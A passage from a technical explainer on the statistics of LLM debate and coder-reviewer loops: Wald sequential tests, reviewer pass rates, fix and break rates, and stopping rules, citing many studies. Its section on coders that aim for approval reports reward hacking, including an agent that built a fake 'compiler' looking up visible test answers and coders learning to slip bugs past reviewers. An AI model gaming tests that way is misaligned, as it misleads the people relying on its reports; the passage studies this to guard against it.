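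The theorem concerns individual beliefs, so debate can still make a majority vote less accurate. With three agents and the same starting weights, the majority vote is right 64.8% of the time before debate and 64.2% after one round.

### Two different martingales

A more familiar result that sounds similar is that, for any observer who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected posterior equals the prior, even if the evidence is excellent. In the standard example with a prior of 0.50, the reviewer returns a pass 60% of the time, which raises the probability of correctness to 0.67, and a fail 40% of the time, which lowers it to 0.25. The weighted average of these posteriors is 0.50, the same as the prior.

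That average covers both correct and incorrect programs. The developer's probability that the program is correct starts at 0.50 and, on average, rises to 0.58 for correct programs and falls to 0.42 for incorrect ones, so it moves toward the truth in both cases.

Choi and colleagues prove that this improvement doesn't happen in their model. On average, the agents' belief in the right answer stays the same, because each agent counts the others' answers as new evidence even though those answers were drawn from beliefs just like its own and no agent has looked at the question again. The theorem therefore applies to debates that bring in no new information about the question. Whether real debates are like that is an empirical matter.

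### How well the model fits

Choi and colleagues tested debates among five agents on seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and judgements of which response is better. They compared the debates with a single agent and with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. Average accuracy, for debates in which every agent read all the others, was:

| Model | Single agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
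|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

For both models, voting without debate did better than debate of either length. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the results of voting and debating differed only slightly.

Whether debate or voting scored higher on GSM8K depended on how answers were extracted. With an older extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to state their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some earlier results in favour of debate may therefore reflect extraction errors.

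The theorem predicts that the average accuracy of individual agents stays constant from round to round. Choi and colleagues describe their results as essentially flat, and several are. Qwen's accuracy stayed at about 80% on medical questions, but on formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. That decline looks more like agents talking each other out of correct answers than like a neutral process. In a separate check on formal logic, Choi and colleagues ran the next round five times from the same starting point, and the average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. The martingale model is a reasonable first approximation for these language models, but it doesn't account for some real declines.

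None of the tasks involved code, and all the agents answered at the same time, whereas a coder and a reviewer take turns. A reviewer that runs the program also learns something that isn't in the transcript. One of Choi and colleagues' experiments suggests how much this could help. When agents were made to keep a correct answer once they had given it, average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. This requires knowing the correct answer, so it is impossible in ordinary use, but a decisive set of tests could serve the same purpose for a program.

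### Ways to give debate a direction

Several later papers keep the model and change one of its assumptions so that belief in the right answer rises on average.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, have each agent state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and train the agents to state it accurately and to use it when reading others' messages. In the example with starting weights of 3 and 2, suppose agents are more confident when they are right, so that each right answer adds 2 to the weights and each wrong answer adds 1. The expected belief then rises from 0.60 to 0.65 in one round. If agents are instead more confident when they are wrong, so that wrong answers count double, it falls to 0.55. Confidence therefore helps only if it tracks correctness, which is why Zhu and colleagues train it instead of just asking for it.

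They also start the debate from more varied answers by sampling a larger pool and choosing those that differ most. Their proof that this helps assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows, which may not always be true. If six of ten sampled answers are right and identical, and the other four are wrong in different ways, the most varied set of five contains the right answer only once. In tests on six question-answering benchmarks, their methods still did better than both ordinary debate and majority voting.

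Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add what they call private critique. After reading the others' answers, an agent examines the arguments and adds some weight of its own, apart from the weight it gives to the others' answers. If the critique puts a larger share of its weight on the right answer than the agent's current belief does, the expected belief rises by

δ/(W + C),

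where δ is the critique's advantage, W is the agent's weight before the round and C is the weight that the round adds. Suppose that in the two-agent example each critique adds a weight of 1, with 0.8 of it on the right answer. The advantage is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the expected belief rises by 0.2/(5 + 3), from 0.600 to 0.625.

Later rounds help less because the agent's accumulated weight makes its belief harder to change. After ten rounds the expected belief is about 0.69, less than halfway from 0.6 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that even with a constant advantage, the guaranteed gain grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The agents also read increasingly similar material and their answers become more correlated, which makes a final vote less useful. These effects could explain why debates often do best after a round or two. To strengthen the critique, Liu and colleagues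 train a model on pairs of its own conflicting solutions and report better debates on mathematics benchmarks.

A third approach starts from a correct proposal. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents the martingale theorem alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues. The 2025 theorem states that expected correctness in the next round is higher if at least one response in the current round is strongly consistent with the truth than if none is.

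This is consistent with the martingale. In the two-agent example, the average belief is 0.63 after a round with at least one right answer and 0.43 after a round with none, but the overall average remains 0.60. Hu and colleagues need further conditions to conclude that debate beats a majority vote. One is that some agent's first response fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. In a coding dialogue, such a response could be a test that exposes a bug, provided the other agent can see that the test is right.

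Yoa and colleagues therefore start a discussion only when it seems likely to help. One agent, the leader, answers alone, and the system accepts the answer if the probabilities the model assigned to its words indicate enough confidence. Otherwise the leader consults one other agent at a time. Their lower bound on the gain in accuracy is the product of three numbers: how often the leader is uncertain, how often a consulted agent then supplies a correct proposal, and how much such a proposal helps. If these were 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the guaranteed gain would be 3 points. The bound assumes that discussion does no harm when nobody supplies a correct proposal, but a reviewer that gives in too easily could violate that assumption.

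### Tests written after reading the code

A coding agent can be influenced by the code it reads as well as by opinions about that code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured what happens when a model writes tests after seeing a faulty program. The study used five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and programming tasks from three benchmarks. Each model wrote ten programs per task. From the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, the researchers discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then chose the one that failed the fewest for each task.

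The same model then wrote tests, either by continuing the conversation in which the faulty program appeared as its own earlier answer or by starting afresh with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution. Tests written in the continued conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the task description alone. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1 mini and was statistically significant for every model.

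Suppose a developer could remove every test with a wrong expected output, so that correct programs always passed. Incorrect programs like those in the experiment would pass 75% of the time if the model had written the tests without seeing the code, and 86% of the time if it had seen the code. A pass would multiply the likelihood ratio by 1/0.75 = 1.33 in the first case and by 1/0.86 = 1.16 in the second. Reaching Wald's boundary of 19 would take 11 passes in the first case and 20 passes in the second, even if the sets of tests were independent. These figures apply to faults that Konstantinou and colleagues selected because they were hard to detect, and tests would catch more of the ordinary ones.

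One model wrote both the program and the tests in a single conversation, so this comparison doesn't test two agents in dialogue. Another experiment comes closer by giving a fresh instance of the model both the task description and the faulty program, as a developer might brief a reviewer. Detection was 9.1 to 18.2 points lower than with the description alone and not significantly different from detection with only the code, which suggests the models largely relied on the program once they had it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't remove the gap.

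The problem was probably in the expected outputs. Tests written from the description alone detected more faults, although they didn't consistently cover more of the code and often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the other tests did. A test can run the input on which a program fails and still pass if its author took the expected output from the program.

Konstantinou and colleagues studied mostly short, self-contained tasks, and they didn't have one model test another's code. They also looked only at incorrect programs, so the detection rates don't show how often the tests would have rejected correct ones. Still, the results support having the reviewer write its tests from the specification before it opens the coder's program, a precaution that takes little extra work. The reviewer can then read the code to look for bugs the tests miss.

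## A known alternative and the variety of incorrect programs

The standard example treats "the program is incorrect" as a simple hypothesis by giving every incorrect program the same 40% chance of passing. In practice, programs can be wrong in many ways, so the hypothesis is composite, meaning that it allows many distributions of verdicts.

Suppose that a third of incorrect programs contain a syntax error, a third misread the specification and a third miss an edge case, and that the reviewer passes them 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, respectively. The average is still 40%. But if repeated verdicts on the same program are independent, Wald's test accepts almost none of the programs with syntax errors, 5% of those that misread the specification and 78% of those that miss an edge case. Overall, it accepts about 28% of incorrect programs, although alpha is 5%.

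### Which bugs reviewers miss

Measured detection rates vary at least this much. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several Python functions and had models review each function five times without a specification. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in pagination, in every run. But it missed the bug in a function that interpolated interest rates by the wrong market convention. In all five runs, it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

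Zietsman then tried four reviewers on bugs that require specialist knowledge. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini found this bug, and it did so every time. None of the four ever found a violation of a medical coding rule. The experiment shows that blind spots exist but not how common they are, because one researcher planted only a few bugs, and five misses in a row are compatible with a detection rate as high as 45%.

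Ordinary bugs show a similar spread. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026), two small models found about half of the bugs in return values but only 22% and 17% of those involving several interacting components. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked 14 models whether programs had certain properties, such as memory safety. In 1,069 cases the models wrongly answered that a property held, and in 148 they wrongly reported a violation. Missed edge cases were the most common reason for the first kind of error, at 44%.

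If a specification is ambiguous, both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it can misread it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 27% of the misjudgements it analysed to ambiguous requirements.

A 70% pass rate for subtle bugs is realistic. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 review 174 code changes that had each introduced a real bug into an established project. It found 27% of the bugs in a single pass and 33% when told to look again for anything it had missed. A reviewer that rejected a change only when it found the bug would have passed about 70% of them. Human reviewers had also missed these bugs, so the bugs are probably harder to find than average.

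### A bug that passes 70% of the time

Take an incorrect program with a subtle bug that the reviewer passes 70% of the time, with independent verdicts. The developer still multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2 for each pass and by 1/3 for each fail. The drift is

0.7 × 0.693 − 0.3 × 1.099 = +0.156.

For incorrect programs it should be negative. Here the total rises on average, so further verdicts tend to push this program towards acceptance.

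Wald's formula for the operating characteristic gives the probability of acceptance for any pass rate q. The first step is to find a power h, other than zero, for which

q × 2^h + (1 − q) × (1/3)^h = 1.

With this choice, the likelihood ratio raised to the power h is a martingale. It starts at 1, so its average when the test stops is also 1. If we ignore overshoot, the test stops at 19 or at 1/19. Writing L for the probability of acceptance,

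L × 19^h + (1 − L) × 19^(−h) = 1, and therefore L = 1/(1 + 19^h).

A pass rate of 40% gives h = 1 and L = 5%, and a pass rate of 80% gives h = −1 and L = 95%, as designed. At 70%, h is about −0.426 and L is about 78%. Allowing for overshoot raises L to about 80%.

| Pass rate | Drift | Probability of acceptance | Average number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.382 | 5% | 6.9 |
| 50% | −0.203 | 18% | 9.4 |
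| 60% | −0.024 | 45% | 11.3 |
| 70% | +0.156 | 78% | 10.5 |
| 80% | +0.335 | 95% | 7.9 |

The break-even pass rate is the one at which the drift is zero:

q × ln 2 = (1 − q) × ln 3, so q = ln 3/(ln 2 + ln 3) = 0.613.

The test is more likely to accept than to reject any program that the reviewer passes more than about 61% of the time, whether or not the program is correct. Lowering alpha makes the test even more likely to accept the program with the subtle bug. With both error rates set to 1%, the boundaries are 99 and 1/99, and the test accepts that program about 88% of the time, because a longer test is more likely to end at the boundary it drifts toward.

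Wald's error bounds don't apply here because the developer's ratio assumes a 0.010 probability of five straight passes, but the actual probability with the subtle bug is 0.168.

### Three classical remedies

Statisticians have several ways to handle a composite alternative, and each gives a different guarantee.

The simplest way to handle incorrect programs with different pass rates is an indifference zone. In factory inspection, a manager may want to accept batches with at most 1% defective items, reject those with at least 3%, and allow either decision in between. The inspector then uses Wald's test to compare 1% with 3%. For code review, the developer could test a pass rate of 80% against 70%, treating the subtle bug as the worst case. A pass then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, and a fail multiplies it by 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. Programs that pass less than 70% of the time are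 even less likely to be accepted, so the limit on wrong acceptances holds for every bug with a pass rate of 70% or less.

With this protection, a correct program needs about 103 verdicts on average, compared with 7.9 in the standard example. The zone is also more harmful here than in a factory, where a batch with 2% defective items is tolerable. An incorrect program that the reviewer passes 75% of the time is still incorrect, and this test would accept it about half the time.

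Wald's own proposal was to average over the alternatives. The developer gives each type of bug a weight and uses the weighted average of their probabilities as the denominator. With equal weights on the three types above, the ratio after five passes is

0.8⁵ / [(0.1⁵ + 0.4⁵ + 0.7⁵)/3] = 5.5,

compared with 32 in the standard example. The test limits the average rate of wrong acceptances, using the developer's weights, to 1/19, or 5.3%. It doesn't limit the rate to 5.3% for each type. A type with weight w could have a rate of up to 5.3%/w, which is about 16% for the missed edge cases. If such bugs are more common than the developer assumed, the actual average will be higher too.

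The generalised likelihood ratio needs no weights. After each verdict, the developer takes the range of pass rates allowed for incorrect programs, say 0% to 70%, finds the rate in that range that best fits the verdicts so far, and uses it in the denominator. If an incorrect program's actual pass rate is in the range, the denominator is at least as large as the probability of the verdicts under the actual rate. The ratio therefore can't overstate the evidence for correctness, and the 5.3% limit on wrong acceptances holds for every such program.

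Rejections have no such protection, because the best-fitting alternative can fit chance fails too well. Two fails at the start fit a pass rate of zero perfectly. Their probability is 0.04 under a correct program and 1 under this alternative, so the ratio is below 1/19 and the test rejects. This happens to 4% of correct programs, and later rejections bring the total above 5%. The developer would have to find a stricter lower boundary, for example by simulation.

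| Denominator | Ratio after five passes | Straight passes to accept | Straight fails to reject | Limit on wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bug passes 40% | 32 | 5 | 3 | Fails for bugs that pass more often |
| Worst case of 70% | 1.9 | 23 | 8 | 5.3% for each bug that passes at most 70% |
| Equal weights on 10%, 40% and 70% | 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 5.3% on average, using those weights |
| Best fit between 0% and 70% | 1.9 | 23 | 2 | 5.3% for each bug that passes at most 70% |

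The average seems the most practical choice for a developer with a rough idea of which bugs are common. It rejects obviously broken programs as quickly as the original test does, and its bounds on both kinds of error hold without simulation. All three remedies still assume that every correct program passes 80% of the time. If their pass rates also vary, the numerator needs similar treatment.

### Bugs the reviewer never notices

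A more cautious developer might choose a worst case closer to 80%. The number of verdicts rises steeply:

| Pass rate of the worst bug | Average verdicts for a correct program |
|---|---|
| 40% | 7.9 |
| 70% | 103 |
| 75% | 378 |
| 79% | about 8,700 |
| 80% | the test never ends |

The last row describes a bug that the reviewer never notices, like the rare-case bugs in the earlier example of repeated verdicts. Every verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 for this bug, so any rule that accepts 95% of correct programs also accepts 95% of programs with the bug.

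When the likelihood is averaged over incorrect programs, bugs that the reviewer cannot detect limit how high the ratio can go. If programs with such bugs make up a share w of incorrect programs, the denominator is at least w times the numerator, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/w. It can reach the acceptance threshold of 19 only if w is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. If the reviewer cannot detect the bugs in a tenth of incorrect programs, the ratio stays below 10 however many times the reviewer passes the program.

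A ratio below 19 may still be enough when most programs are correct to begin with. With a ratio close to 10, the probability that the program is correct is about 99% if the prior is 0.91 and about 91% if the prior is 0.50. To raise these figures, the developer needs evidence that depends on whether the missing type of bug is present. In Zietsman's experiments, executable examples of the required behaviour caught every planted bug, including the ones that no reviewer found. Zietsman wrote the examples knowing where the bugs were, so they would catch a smaller share of unknown bugs.

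### Estimating pass rates from past runs

Papamarkou and colleagues estimate a reviewer's pass rates from past programs labelled correct or incorrect, using this formula for each group:

(number of passes + 1)/(number of programs + 2).

Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1. Without this, a reviewer that happened to pass no incorrect programs in the sample would have an infinite likelihood ratio, and its next pass would end the test with the program accepted as correct.

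Incorrect programs can be as scarce as the wrong answers in Morandi's calibration. Qwen3-Coder has a 96% success rate on HumanEvalFix, so three programs for each of its 164 tasks include about 19 incorrect ones. Some of these are attempts at the same task, yet together they must represent every way in which this coder can fail.

A recent benchmark shows how much depends on one or two verdicts. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes agents that write scientific software, whose code goes through automatic checks and then to a language-model reviewer. The paper tests eight models as the reviewer by planting defects in the code. The strictest, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed one of the 47 defective changes that reached it and 29 of 69 changes with no planted defect.

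The raw ratio for a pass is (29/69)/(1/47), or about 20, just enough for Wald's test to accept. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each group lowers it to about 10. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate on defective changes runs from 0.05% to 11%, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to several hundred. In two later runs, the same reviewer rejected the defect it had passed before, and those runs alone would have given an infinite raw ratio.

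Planted defects pose another problem. The researchers chose how many of each type to plant, so the overall rate may not match what a coder would produce. Even a random sample of 47 incorrect programs has a 9% chance of missing a type that makes up 5% of all incorrect programs, which is about the share at which an unnoticed bug rules out acceptance.

Labels based on tests may miss the subtlest bugs. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real code changes that had passed review but introduced a defect, which developers repaired a median of 88 days later. They gave the original tasks to 11 models. On average, the models passed the original tasks' tests 60.7% of the time, but passed both those and the later tests for the defect only 14.8% of the time. About three quarters of the programs that passed the original tests therefore failed the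 later ones.

The benchmark includes only tasks where a human developer had made such a mistake, so the share would be lower on ordinary tasks. The task descriptions also didn't mention the defects, so some of these programs arguably met their specification. But a developer who labelled them with the original tests would count them as correct. The incorrect group would then contain mainly the more obvious bugs, and the reviewer would look better at catching bugs than it is.

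### New coders, new tasks and new prompts

Pass rates measured on one coder's programs can be wrong for another's, even with the same reviewer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) had models write annotations that let software prove a program correct. GPT-4 made syntax errors in 27% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1%. In the example with three types of bug, suppose a new coder correctly writes every program in which the old one made a syntax error. The remaining incorrect programs pass 55% of the time on average, so a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 0.8/0.55 = 1.45 instead of 2.

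Better coders can therefore make a reviewer's approval weaker evidence. The approved programs may still be more reliable, because more of them were correct to start with. If the old prior was 0.50, the new one is 0.67, and the probability of correctness after one pass rises from 67% to 74%. A developer who kept the old likelihood ratio of 2 would calculate 80%.

The type of task affects the mix of errors too. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), crashes accounted for 23% of failed test cases on problems with known efficient algorithms and 44% on NP-complete problems, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The mix also depended on the model. On the problems with efficient algorithms, two mid-sized Gemma models exceeded the time limit in 60% to 70% of their failures, while the strongest models rarely did.

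Papamarkou and colleagues measured the combined effect on one reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the difference between its pass rates for correct and incorrect programs. For programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 0.97 on HumanEvalFix and −0.10 on the middle tier of LiveCodeBench, where the reviewer passed incorrect programs slightly more often than correct ones. A developer who calibrated on HumanEvalFix and worked on tasks like those in LiveCodeBench's middle tier would treat each approval as strong evidence that the program was correct, although it would be weak evidence that the program was incorrect.

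The reviewer's error rates also depend on its instructions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether short programs met their requirements. When they also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o's wrong rejections on HumanEval rose from 43 to 120 of 164 correct programs, and its wrong acceptances fell from four to none. When asked for an explanation but not a fix, the smaller Mistral Small 3.1 accepted 14.6% of incorrect programs instead of 6.7%. A change to the prompt therefore calls for a new calibration, and it is hard to predict which kind of error will increase.

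### Coders that aim for approval

So far we have assumed that the coder makes mistakes without regard to the reviewer. A coder that tries to win approval changes which mistakes reach the reviewer.

A coder can raise the pass rate of its incorrect programs without being deceptive if it shows each draft privately to a copy of the reviewer and submits only those that pass. Of the incorrect programs submitted, 58% now miss an edge case, 33% misread the specification and 8% contain a syntax error. Their average pass rate rises from 40% to 55%, and to 62% after a second private check. Correct programs still pass 80% of the time. With one private check, the original Wald test would accept about 47% of the incorrect programs submitted, up from 28%.

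Training on the reviewer's approval could have a larger effect, since it rewards any change that makes an incorrect program more likely to pass. The coder might learn to produce bugs that the reviewer rarely notices, or to add reassuring comments. If incorrect programs passed as often as correct ones, an approval would carry no information about correctness, but it would still have a likelihood ratio of 2 under the old calibration.

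In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of effect for tests. They gave agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database, each with a full specification and visible tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping rows. Hidden tests combined the same features, as the specification required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed a large share of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the average gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points.

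In an extreme case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the visible test inputs and looked up the answers. More often, the features worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although some of it may come from ordinary mistakes in combining features. The cause does not affect the likelihood ratio. If correct and incorrect programs both pass the visible tests almost every time, passing them multiplies the odds by about 1.

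Continued work on the program didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened. Keeping the version with the best visible score gave the largest gap for Codex but not for another agent, OpenCode, so selecting for a high score isn't always harmful. These agents worked against fixed tests, and a language-model reviewer may be easier or harder than such tests to satisfy with a program that doesn't meet the specification.

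A developer can guard against the problem by calibrating on programs that the coder produces with its current process, including any private checks, and by withholding some tests and their results from the coder. If the coder starts revising its program to pass those tests, their old pass rates no longer apply.

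## Programs that change between rounds

Wald's test assumes that the hypothesis stays the same while observations arrive. In a coding dialogue, "the candidate program is correct" refers to a different program after every revision. If the reviewer has judged versions one to four once each, the four verdicts concern four different programs, some of which may be correct and others not.

Adding up such verdicts can make the test reject a working program or accept a broken one. After fail verdicts on the first three versions, the test would reject version four before any review of it, even if the coder had just fixed the bug. After five pass verdicts on version three, it would accept version four even if the latest edit had broken the program.

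Discarding the old verdicts would waste information, because a revision often leaves most of the program unchanged. How much those verdicts reveal about the new version depends on how often revisions fix incorrect programs and how often they break correct ones.

### How a revision changes the probability

The fix rate is the probability that a revision makes an incorrect program correct, and the break rate is the probability that it makes a correct program incorrect. If b is the probability that the current version is correct, the probability for the next version is

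b × (1 − break rate) + (1 − b) × fix rate.

Suppose the fix rate is 0.2, the break rate is 0.05 and 300 of 1,000 programs are correct. On average, revising each program once breaks 15 and fixes 140, which leaves 425 correct. The probability that a program is correct rises from 0.30 to 0.425, then to 0.519 and 0.589 after two more revisions. It tends to 0.80, because with 800 correct programs a revision breaks 40 and fixes 40 on average.

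When the probability is above 80%, a further revision lowers it. For example, if five independent passes have raised it to 97%, one more revision by the coder lowers it to 93%.

In general, the probability tends to

fix rate/(fix rate + break rate),

and each revision multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − fix rate − break rate, here 0.75. Old evidence fades at the same pace. If the verdicts on version one raised the probability by 20 percentage points, about 8 of those points remain after three revisions.

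*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for models that repeatedly correct their own answers, and *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two-state model. The 2025 experiments covered eight older models and eight benchmarks, including HumanEval. Rates from a single round of correction predicted accuracy over five rounds well. But the models received no outside feedback, so the experiments don't show that the rates stay constant when a reviewer reports a new bug each round.

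Papamarkou and colleagues apply this formula when the program changes and Bayes' rule when a verdict arrives. If the prior is 0.50 and five successive versions each pass once, the two updates together give a 95% probability that the fifth version is correct. Five passes on a single version give 97%. With one verdict per version, a longer run of passes can't raise the probability above about 96%, because at that level each revision lowers it by as much as the next pass raises it.

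### Measured fix and break rates

A developer can estimate the fix and break rates from old dialogues by running the hidden tests on consecutive versions and counting how often the result changes. On the hard tier of LiveCodeBench, Papamarkou and colleagues measured a fix rate of about 0.07. With that fix rate and a break rate of 0.05, the limit would be 58% instead of 80%.

Some coders break programs more often than they fix them. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models look for bugs in C++ contest programs for round after round, without test results or any record of earlier rounds. In one setup the model rewrote the whole file, and in the other it made a single edit per round. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with random sampling switched off, were:

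| First version | Type of revision | Fix rate | Break rate | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Single edit | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Incorrect | Whole file | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |
| Correct | Single edit | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| Correct | Whole file | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |

The limits are rough. They depend on whether the first version was correct, which they wouldn't if the same two constant rates described every program. Still, someone who starts with correct programs and lets this model search for bugs indefinitely should expect most of them to end up incorrect.

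Some dialogues never settled on a final program. In one, the model changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, then reversed the edit in the next round. Both times, its explanation described the new expression as the error. Other dialogues alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the user got a working program depended on which round the loop stopped in.

Results can be much better when the coder gets evidence from running the program. *RefactorAssist* (2026) describes a system that uses compiler messages and failed unit tests to repair faulty refactorings (changes to the structure of code that should not change its behaviour). The pass rate rose from 68.4% to 93.4% after ten iterations, although part of the gain came from automatic fixes that needed no model.

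The system sends only failing programs to the repair loop, so it can't break one that already passes. With a break rate of zero, any constant fix rate above zero would eventually bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 100%. But success means passing the tests, so a program that passes them with an undetected bug never gets repaired.

### Fix rates that fall from round to round

Early work on repeated debugging found that most of the benefit came in the first few attempts. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models an initial attempt and five rounds of debugging on HumanEval. They modelled the effectiveness of attempt t as

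E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. The half-life is ln 2/λ, which comes to about half an attempt for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder. Most of the models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every task within about two attempts, which left too few failures to fit a curve. A newer benchmark, *Asuka-Bench* (2026), gives coding agents vague requests for 50 projects and lets them refine the results over three rounds. One agent started with 44.3% of tasks passing and repaired 66.0% of the failures in the second round. Every model repaired a smaller share of the remaining failures in the third round than in the second.

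The fix rate can fall from one revision to the next even if the coder doesn't get worse, because the remaining incorrect programs are increasingly those it can't fix. Suppose the coder can't fix half of the incorrect programs, and each revision has a 40% chance of fixing any given program in the other half. Out of 1,000 incorrect programs, the first revision fixes 200, or 20%. The second fixes 120 of the remaining 800 (15%), and the third fixes 72 of the remaining 680 (11%). A developer who expects later revisions to match the first one's fix rate will overestimate how many programs they fix.

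Adnan and Kuhn also tried clearing the conversation and starting again from the task description, within the same budget of six attempts. Llama 3.1 8B then solved 82.3% of the tasks instead of 72.6%, and most stronger models gained less.

The revision formula helps show when to start over with a new program. If the prior probability that a program is correct is 30%, one fail lowers it to 12.5%. A revision with a fix rate of 0.2 raises it back to 29%, about the same as for a new program. With a fix rate of 0.07, it would reach only 18%, so a new program would be more likely to be correct. This comparison overstates the new program's chances, though, because a fail also suggests that the task is hard.

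### Stopping at the first approval

A coder that revises after every rejection gives the reviewer repeated chances to make a mistake. Suppose five successive versions are all incorrect and each has an independent 40% chance of passing. The chance that the reviewer approves at least one is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92.

A stricter reviewer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A reviewer with a 5% chance of passing each incorrect version approves at least one of five incorrect versions in 23% of dialogues, and at least one of ten in 40%. The figures would be lower if the versions shared a bug that the reviewer reliably caught.

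In practice, the coder fixes some of the programs along the way. Take again a first version with a 30% chance of being correct, a fix rate of 0.2 and a break rate of 0.05. The reviewer is the one from the standard example, its verdicts are independent, and the coder makes at most five versions. Different rules then give:

| Rule | Dialogues that end with an accepted program | Accepted programs that are correct |
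|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first pass | 97% | 46% |
| Stop when one version passes twice in a row | 85% | 65% |
| Run a new Wald test on each version | 76% | 90% |
| Take the fifth version without any review | 100% | 64% |

Stopping at the first approval does worse than ignoring the reviewer and taking the fifth version. More than half of the dialogues end in the first round, when most programs are still incorrect, so the coder never makes the later fixes. This comparison depends on the assumed rates, and taking the fifth version would be a poor choice if revisions broke more programs than they fixed.

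Starting a new Wald test for each version keeps the hypothesis fixed during each test, but requires eight or nine verdicts per version on average. The error rate also applies to each test separately, and a dialogue may contain several tests. If a dialogue has five versions and all are incorrect, tests with an actual error rate of 3.5% will accept one of them in about 16% of such dialogues.

To keep the total near 5%, the developer can divide alpha among the versions, allowing 1% for each. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance never exceeds the sum of the separate chances, even if the versions are closely related. With beta still at 0.05, the upper boundary becomes 95, and a version needs seven straight passes instead of five.

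When the sequential test restarts, the developer can keep some of what it learned from earlier versions. If an input exposed a bug in version one, the reviewer can run it again on version four. Test cases are therefore more useful to keep than verdicts, since rerunning them produces evidence about the current program.

### Work after the first passing test

The most detailed evidence on when a coder should stop comes from Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*. They recorded about 6,000 runs in which a single agent repaired software from SWE-bench Verified, using eight open models and two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and instructions). They replayed the recorded commands to recover the patch (the agent's changes to the code) after each command, then ran the hidden tests on these intermediate patches.

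A rule that only ends a run doesn't affect anything the agent does beforehand. The researchers could therefore calculate what each rule would have submitted, and at what cost, without running the model again. Comparing two outcomes of the same run also removes much of the random variation. They estimate that detecting a change of two percentage points takes 56 tasks this way, compared with 1,184 using separate runs.

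In mini-SWE-agent, the simpler scaffold, Qwen3.6-27B's own tests passed in 60% of runs. The model then ran an average of 18 more commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, it submitted the same patch it had when the tests passed.

Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's own tests had passed, but continuing after a passing test rarely fixed the patch. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs with a passing test had an incorrect patch at that point, and only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one. An agent that continued with an incorrect patch would usually still have submitted an incorrect one, later and at greater cost.

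Yang and colleagues tested two simple stopping rules. One submits the patch at the first passing test, and the other waits until the same patch has passed twice:

| Agent | Rule | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | Two passes | 22.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | First pass | 59.9% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | Two passes | 54.2% | −2.8 |
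| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | First pass | 19.0% | +1.7 |
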